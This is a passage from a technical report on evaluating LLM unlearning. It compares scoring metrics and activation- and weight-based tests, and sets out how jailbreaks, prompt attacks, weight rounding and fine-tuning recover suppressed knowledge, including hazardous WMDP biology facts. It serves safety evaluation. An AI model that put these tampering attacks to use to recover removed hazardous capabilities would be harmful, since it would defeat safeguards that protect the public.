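### Slow relearning may only show resistance to training

Suppressed knowledge often returns quickly with retraining, but slow relearning does not prove that knowledge was removed, because a developer can make a model hard to train without removing anything. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) tries to slow relearning by repeatedly blending the model's weights with random ones, partly to bring them closer to the state of an untrained network, which learns more slowly. If each round kept 90% of the existing weights, about 12% of their original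 contribution would remain after 20 rounds. Enough blending would destroy the stored facts, but relearning could slow down well before that.

The theory behind MCU raises the same difficulty. It predicts that changes along minor directions take many more steps to reverse, but not that they remove the information. The theory would predict a score near 25% after a fixed amount of retraining even if the model still stored the facts.

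Deeb and Roger tested their attack on RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, they reached about the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the original model. They also note that TAR, another method of this kind, fails against techniques that train only a small number of weights. Slow relearning under one set of training conditions may therefore be due more to those conditions than to the model.

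Longer retraining doesn't always make an attack more successful. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments on TOFU, the attack became less successful after 40 steps, perhaps because the new training had begun to overwrite the old facts. Testers should therefore measure accuracy throughout the retraining, choose the best stopping point on one set of facts, and report the result on another, so that they don't report a score that was high by chance.

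Deeb and Roger object to using relearning speed mainly because testers have no baseline, but a filtered model can provide one. To help identify resistance to training, the tester could also teach both models new, invented facts of the same kind and difficulty, and see whether the unlearned model is slow to learn those too.

| Relearning the lost facts, compared with a never-exposed model | Learning new facts, compared with the same model | Most likely explanation |
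|---|---|---|
| Faster | Equally fast | The weights still contain some of the information |
| Equally fast | Equally fast | The information may be gone, or this training can't reach it |
| Slower | Slower | The model resists training, so its speed reveals little about what it knows |
| Slower | Equally fast | Unlearning has pushed down these particular answers |

The last case is evidence that information remains, though it may look like very thorough forgetting. Gradient ascent can make the right answer far less likely than it would be in a model that had never seen it, so the model needs more training to relearn that answer. A tester could train copies of the model on different possible answers, such as 1947, 1948 and 1949 for the founding of the WHO. If the true answers consistently take longest to learn, the weights still contain information about which answers are right.

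## Choosing a score and combining the tests into a verdict

The result of an attack depends partly on how the tester scores the model's answers. The same model can appear to have lost a fact under one score and kept it under another.

### Four ways to score an answer

Suppose a tester asks which city the invented author Marta Quill was born in, and the reference answer is "Marta Quill was born in the Norwegian city of Tromsø". If each word counts as one token, the answer has ten.

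Perplexity is lower when the model assigns the reference answer a higher probability. ROUGE-L scores an answer that the model writes freely. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both answers, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of the reference.

Exact memorisation is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when it sees the question and all the correct tokens so far:

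$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_k = y_k]$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the reference, $y_k$ is the correct token at position $k$, and $\hat{y}_k$ is the model's top prediction for that position. The bracket is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 otherwise.

Extraction strength depends on how much of the answer the tester has to reveal before the model can finish it:

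$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k^*}{n}$$

where $k^*$ is the smallest number of opening tokens after which the model writes all the remaining ones correctly. If the model needs to see "Marta Quill was", $k^*$ is 3 and the extraction strength is 0.7. A model that needs no help scores 1. A model that still gets the city wrong after seeing the first nine tokens scores 0, because the tester has to reveal all ten.

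Two imaginary models show how the scores differ. One has learned how such answers are phrased but not the city, so it writes "Bergen" instead of "Tromsø". The other has stored the city but has learned to reply "I don't know", although it completes the sentence correctly once it is given the word "Marta". Each model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 at every position except its one weak point, where it gives 0.001.

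| Score | Doesn't know the city | Knows the city but won't say it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.9 | 0 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Extraction strength | 0 | 0.9 |

Only extraction strength gives the higher score to the model that stores the fact. Perplexity and exact memorisation don't distinguish the models, and ROUGE-L ranks them in the wrong order because nine of the ten words are just phrasing.

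It does so because the city comes last. If the reference were "Tromsø is the city in which Marta Quill was born", the first word would reveal the answer, and a model never exposed to facts about Quill could complete the rest from the question and score 0.9. A model that had stored the city but predicted "raised" as the last word would score 0. Testers should therefore put the fact at the end of the reference answer and calculate the same score for a model never exposed to that fact.

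The Truth Ratio, in the version that Dorna and colleagues use, reduces the effect of phrasing in another way. It compares the probability of a correct answer with that of a wrong answer of similar structure:

$$\text{Truth Ratio} = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{p(\text{correct}) + p(\text{wrong})}$$

If the sentence ending in "Tromsø" has a probability of 0.03 and the one ending in "Bergen" 0.01, the ratio is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. The wrong answer has to be as plausible as the right one, since a model can give an absurd alternative a low probability without storing the fact.

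### Which scores stay stable under attack

Wang and colleagues chose a score by looking for the one that attacks would disturb least. Their causal graph assumes that attacks do not change stored knowledge, so a score that tracks knowledge should rank unlearned models similarly before and after an attack.

They applied four unlearning methods to two models, Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, with three sizes of TOFU forget set, for 24 combinations. For each score, they then measured the Pearson correlation between its values before and after each of their four attacks. Besides the four scores above, they tested KL divergence, which measures how far the unlearned model's predictions have moved from the original model's. It behaved much like perplexity.

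Relearning disturbed the scores most, and ROUGE-L was the least stable. Probing also had a large effect, and the correlation turned negative for perplexity on the retained facts. Extraction strength was the most stable score under both attacks, and it did about as well as perplexity and exact memorisation under jailbreaks and token noise. Wang and colleagues therefore recommended extraction strength, which also does not need a retrained comparison model.

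The case for extraction strength is weaker than it looks, because it clearly did best only under relearning and probing, the two attacks that used the forgotten facts as training data. Some of the change in the scores was therefore real learning by the model or the decoder, which a good score should reflect. The jailbreaks were the fairest test because they added no knowledge, and three scores did about equally well on them.

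A linear relationship between scores before and after an attack can also hold when the attack raises every score. If three models score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 before an attack and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 after it, the correlation is perfect, even though models that seemed to have forgotten most of the facts can now recite them. Combining results from two models could also raise the correlation. On the retained facts, Phi-1.5 had an extraction strength of 0.44 before unlearning and Llama-2-7B had 0.83. A gap that large can produce a high correlation even if the score is unstable within each model.

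Most importantly, a stable score may not track knowledge, so a tester needs separate evidence that the score is higher when the model has the facts.

### Which scores track knowledge

Dorna and colleagues tested this on their 30 models with the TOFU facts and 30 without, all versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The first group had learned the facts from the original questions, paraphrases or biographies. The second group was trained on similar material, including the same questions with wrong answers. For each score, the researchers calculated the AUC, here the chance that a model with the facts scores higher than one without.

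Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, repeated the test and added 150 unlearned models. They also measured whether relearning the lost facts raised an unlearned model's score by the same amount as a never-exposed model's:

$$R = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_u - \Delta_n|}{|\Delta_u| + |\Delta_n|}$$

Here $\Delta_u$ is the unlearned model's gain and $\Delta_n$ is the never-exposed model's gain. If they are equal, $R$ is 1. If $\Delta_u$ is 0.6 and $\Delta_n$ is 0.2, $R$ is 0.5, which suggests that the unlearned model retained knowledge the score did not detect.

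| Score | AUC, Dorna and colleagues | AUC, Lee and colleagues | Stability under relearning, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

These results support using extraction strength more strongly than Wang and colleagues' correlations do. The Truth Ratio separates the two groups slightly better, but it changes far more when an unlearned model relearns. In both studies, extraction strength had the best combined result for separation and stability among scores based on a model's output. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) has since extended the same kind of test to models that also process images.

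None of the 60 models used to calculate the AUC had gone through unlearning. A high AUC therefore shows only that a score can detect facts in models that haven't been trained to suppress them, which is the easy case. A fairer test would include a third group of models that contain the facts but have been trained not to output them.

Extraction strength also depends on wording. Before any unlearning, Wang and colleagues' Llama-2-7B scored 0.77 on one set of TOFU answers but only 0.41 on paraphrases of them. A low score on the original wording may therefore mean only that the model has lost that wording but still holds the fact, so testers should score paraphrases as well.

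### Copying activations between models

Lee and colleagues propose a score based on the unlearned model's activations rather than its output. They copy these activations into the original model, one layer at a time, at the positions where the model is about to produce the answer. If the original model can still produce the answer from them, the information must have survived unlearning.

Some drop in the answer's probability might come from the copying alone, so they first copy activations from a never-exposed model. For each layer $l$, they calculate

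$$\text{share erased}_l = \frac{\Delta^{u}_l}{\Delta^{n}_l}$$

where $\Delta^{u}_l$ is the drop in the answer's log-probability with the unlearned model's activations and $\Delta^{n}_l$ the drop with the never-exposed model's. They limit the result to between 0 and 1. If the never-exposed activations lower the log-probability by 2.0 and the unlearned ones by 0.5, the layer has lost a quarter of the information. The final score averages the layers, giving more weight to those with a larger $\Delta^{n}_l$ and skipping those where it is negligible.

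This score had an AUC of 0.97, the highest of the 20 scores compared. The best cut-off between models with and without the facts was 0.77. In one example, a model had learned to say that it didn't know an author's genre, which was historical fiction. Decoding the middle layers into words suggested that 80% of the information had gone, while copying the activations suggested 21%. Another model trained to say "I don't know" scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on names, titles and other facts, so a single average can hide large differences between kinds of fact.

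The method needs a never-exposed model to set the scale. Without one, Lee and colleagues could still rank the 150 unlearned models almost identically (rank correlation 0.994), but they couldn't say how high a score should count as erased. The 0.77 cut-off comes from one small model and one dataset, and other models may need a different cut-off.

Like a probe, it is also hard to interpret when applied to methods such as RMU. A low score is good evidence that information remains, but a high score could come from disrupted activations rather than removed information.

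### Measuring how sensitive the weights are

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, examine the weights instead. Their method, published in September 2026, measures how strongly a small change in each weight would affect the model's predictions on a collection of texts. For weight $i$, the sensitivity is

$$F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

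Here $N$ is the number of texts and $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the model's loss on text $x$. The main result is how much the whole list of sensitivities changes during unlearning:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\lVert F_{\text{before}} - F_{\text{after}} \rVert}{\lVert F_{\text{before}} \rVert} \times 100\%$$

If a model had only two weights, with sensitivities of 4 and 3 before unlearning and 4 and 2 afterwards, the shift would be $1/5$, or 20%. TRIAGE also measures changes in the curvature of the loss, but it doesn't use them to classify models.

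Ataee and Triantafillou calculate the shift on the forget set, on related material that the model should keep, and on general text from Wikipedia. They put each model into one of four classes. If every shift is below 1.5%, unlearning had almost no effect ("no-op"). If the shift on general text exceeds 1% and is at least three-quarters of the larger of the other two shifts, the change is "globally destructive". Otherwise, it is "partially localized" if the forget set shifted more than the related material, and "collateral dominant" if it didn't.

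The table gives some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP. DPO (direct preference optimisation) is the older training method that NPO was derived from, and Obliviate is another unlearning method. The last column gives the fall in accuracy on hazardous questions as a percentage of the original accuracy.

| Method | Shift, forget set | Shift, related material | Shift, general text | Class | Fall in accuracy |
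|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obliviate | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.93% | No-op | 0.6% |
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | Partially localized | 48.4% |
| NPO | 6.06% | 12.24% | 1.85% | Collateral dominant | 29.4% |
| DPO | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% | Collateral dominant | 9.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | Globally destructive | 55.1% |

The same experiment shows how misleading perplexity can be. NPO and DPO each multiplied the model's perplexity on the hazardous texts by about $10^{31}$, but the model trained with DPO could still answer nearly as many questions as before.

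Ataee and Triantafillou tested whether the shift predicts recovery by retraining 11 of the unlearned models on 50 documents from the forget set. Models with a larger shift on the forget set tended to regain more accuracy (rank correlation 0.65, $p = 0.03$), so a large internal change did not indicate lasting removal. RMU regained 27.4 percentage points and a variant called Adaptive-RMU regained 30.2.

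Much of this correlation may arise because a model can only regain accuracy it has lost. Three of the 11 models were no-ops that had hardly forgotten anything, so they had almost nothing to recover. The RMU figures also fit this explanation. Gradient ascent brought accuracy down to chance, or about 25%, a relative fall of 55.1%, so the original model must have scored about 56%. RMU's fall of 48.4% would then be about 27 points and Adaptive-RMU's fall of 53.9% about 30 points, which is almost exactly what each regained. The experimenters could test whether the shift adds any information by correlating it with the share of lost accuracy that returned.

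The shift on general text is more useful. Gradient ascent and two other globally destructive methods caused large shifts on general text and poor accuracy on ordinary questions, which suggests that the models had collapsed. Without these measurements, the fact that the models regained at most 1.2 points could be mistaken for excellent resistance.

Ataee and Triantafillou say that a shift doesn't prove removal, because suppressing a fact or rerouting the computation behind it would also change the weights' sensitivity. Most of the shifts on TOFU were close to zero, which is also ambiguous, because unlearning may have failed or removing a few recently learned facts may take only a small change. Lee and colleagues used the same sensitivities to compute a different score, which separated models with and without the facts with an AUC of only 0.71. Like Peleg and colleagues' clustering measure,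 TRIAGE is better for choosing which models to investigate than for determining what they know.

### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran the broadest comparison of attacks. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight versions of the model during each, and added one publicly released model, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge that WMDP's biology questions test.

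Five of their 11 attacks changed only the prompt. The other six, which they call tampering attacks, changed the model's activations or weights. Two added a disturbance to the activations, one deleted weights, and three trained the model further. Each prompt attack had to use a single piece of text that worked for every question, which makes it much harder for the text to contain the answers.

The table shows the best version of the model for several methods. The conversation score comes from MT-Bench, a test of long written answers, and runs from 0 to 1. Gradient difference is gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set.

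| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

RMU lowered accuracy by 0.44. The best prompt attack restored 0.08 of that and the best tampering attack 0.31:

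$$\frac{0.34 - 0.26}{0.70 - 0.26} \approx 18\% \qquad \frac{0.57 - 0.26}{0.70 - 0.26} \approx 70\%$$

The first figure is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because the best prompt also raised the accuracy of the original model by 0.05, and that model had no hidden knowledge to recover. The contrast is even greater for circuit breaking, where prompts restored 5% of the lost accuracy and tampering restored 91%. A tester who used only prompts would have seen almost no sign of the knowledge.

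TAR looks much more resistant, since tampering restored only 19% of what it had lost. But its conversation score had fallen from 0.78 to 0.12, so the model could hardly hold a conversation. Che and colleagues combine forgetting and damage in a single score:

$$S = \frac{\text{fall in hazardous accuracy} - \text{fall in general ability}}{\text{original hazardous accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

General ability is measured as a weighted average of the conversation score, which counts for half, and two multiple-choice tests. It fell by 0.06 for RMU and by 0.38 for TAR. With chance accuracy at 0.25, RMU scores $(0.44 - 0.06)/0.45 = 0.84$ and TAR scores $(0.42 - 0.38)/0.45 = 0.09$.

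Damage alone may not explain TAR's resistance, though. Gradient difference did as badly as TAR in conversation, yet tampering brought its accuracy back to 0.67. A badly damaged model can therefore still store the knowledge, and further training can repair the model. Since TAR is designed to withstand retraining, its resistance doesn't show whether the model has lost the knowledge or has just become hard to train.

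### How much the attacks overlap

Che and colleagues used principal component analysis to check how much the 11 attacks measured the same thing. They listed how much each attack raised each model's accuracy, giving more weight to models with better unlearning scores. Three components explained 89% of the variation, so three numbers per model would be enough to reconstruct most of the 11 results. The first component mainly separated the two attacks that retrained models on biology papers from all the others.

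Suppose each of three attacks has a 30% chance of missing knowledge that is still there. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is $0.3^3$, or 2.7%. If they always fail together, it is 30%. Che and colleagues' prompt attacks were close to the second case, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. Five failed prompt attacks are therefore only slightly stronger evidence than one that the knowledge is gone, and a tester learns more by adding a different kind of attack. The correlations could be lower for other models, since all 65 models tested were derived from one original model and most were snapshots from the same few training runs.

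Retraining was the strongest kind of attack. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two biology retraining attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks. On 60 of the 65, it also matched or beat a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Retraining gives developers a suitably cautious estimate of how bad an attack could get.

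It is less suitable for measuring what the model had stored. Some of the retraining runs used papers from WMDP's forget set, which could have taught the model an answer or enough about the subject to rule out wrong options. Che and colleagues didn't run the attacks on a model that had never seen the material, so we can't tell how much of RMU's rise to 0.57 came from new learning. Retraining may score higher than prompts because it reaches more stored knowledge, teaches the model something new, or both.

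Some of their other runs avoid most of this problem. In one, they updated the weights once, using 64 excerpts from non-hazardous biology papers, and accuracy rose by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The excerpts totalled at most about 33,000 tokens of general biology, so they probably didn't supply the answers to hundreds of specialised questions. This gain is much better evidence of stored knowledge than the highest score from any attack. Without a never-exposed control, though, some of it could reflect better test-taking.

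Che and colleagues write in their summary that fine-tuning can undo unlearning within 16 steps, but their list of settings includes runs of up to 50 steps. This discrepancy doesn't affect the single-update result.

### Separating forgetting from damage

Any score can fall because the model has stopped working. Wang and colleagues deal with this by mixing the weights of the original and unlearned models:

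$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$$

They look for the largest $\alpha$ at which the mixture keeps about 90% of the original model's extraction strength on retained facts, or 95% for the smaller model. They can then compare unlearning methods at roughly equal levels of damage.

For Llama-2-7B and ten forgotten authors, gradient ascent at first seemed to have erased everything, but its score on the retained facts was also near zero. In the mixture, its extraction strength on the forgotten facts was 0.70, compared with 0.77 before unlearning and 0.11 for NPO. Most of the apparent forgetting under gradient ascent therefore came from general damage.

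Mixing helps in choosing a method, but it creates a new model, so a verdict on the model a developer plans to release has to come from testing that model. The verdict also has to include that model's scores on retained facts, safe questions from the same field and ordinary conversation.

### An example with four tests

In this invented example, a tester asks for written answers about 200 isolated facts and marks each answer right or wrong against a fixed key. The tester has four models: the unlearned model, the original, one that was never exposed to the facts, and a control that knows the facts but has learned to withhold them. None of the attacks can supply the answers.

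| Test | Original | Never-exposed | Withholding control | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 88% | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 80% | 5% | 62% | 7% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 82% | 4% | 58% | 35% |
| Retraining on unrelated facts | 90% | 8% | 85% | 49% |

The jailbreaks work well on the control and do almost nothing to the unlearned model, but rounding and retraining show that the unlearned model still contains many of the facts. A tester who ran only the jailbreaks might wrongly conclude that the facts were gone, even with a proper control.

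After retraining, the unlearned model scores 41 points higher than the never-exposed model, and the original scores 82 points higher. The unlearned model therefore retains about half of the original's advantage. With 200 facts, the margin of error on the 41 points is roughly 8 points either way. Unlike the recovery rate, this calculation subtracts the never-exposed model's score.

The same retraining restores 94% of the advantage in the control, so the attack can evidently reverse that kind of suppression. The missing half may therefore have been erased, although unlearning could have hidden it in a way that the control doesn't reproduce.

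Different attacks may also recover different facts. Retraining produced 98 correct answers and rounding produced 70. If 20 of those 70 were facts that retraining had missed, the attacks together recovered 118 of the 200. Lucky guesses also add up across attacks, so the tester should make the same combined count for the never-exposed model and subtract it.

The tester shouldn't average the four results, because the jailbreaks' failure doesn't cancel the success of retraining.

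### From results to a verdict

The table below gives a verdict for each such pattern. The first row that fits, reading from the top, applies. Successful attacks come first because they are informative even when the model is damaged, as gradient difference shows. "Advantage" means how much better the original model does than a never-exposed one after the same attack, and "nearly all" means about 80% or more. That threshold is this report's own convention, and a tester who prefers another should choose it before seeing the results.

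A verdict applies to the facts tested, not the whole subject. When Che and colleagues gave their models a different biology test, written by the UK AI Security Institute, the scores correlated at only 0.64 with those on WMDP.

| Pattern of results | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that can't supply the answers restores nearly all of the advantage, and the never-exposed model stays low | Suppressed | Several models trained to forget the Harry Potter novels, after Zhang and colleagues rounded their weights |
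| General abilities are intact, but the model gives right answers reliably less often than a never-exposed one | Suppressed, at least in part | A model trained to choose every option except the right one |
| Such attacks restore part of the advantage and then level off, although they restore nearly all of it in a model that only withholds the facts | Partly lost | The 200 facts above |
| General abilities are intact, the model matches a never-exposed one before and after several different kinds of attack, and the same attacks work on a model that only withholds the facts | Removed, as far as these attacks can tell | Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays after gradient ascent come closest, but they tested them only by retraining |
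| The attacks fail, and the model also fails safe questions, retained facts or ordinary conversation | Model damaged, with no verdict on the facts | TAR in Che and colleagues' tests |
| The only successful attacks could have supplied the answers, and nobody ran them on a never-exposed model | Undecided | Rybak and colleagues' prompt search on WMDP |
| The attacks fail, but they were all of one kind or nobody checked that they could find hidden facts | Undecided | MLP Breaking with both MCU and CIR, which its developers tested only by retraining |
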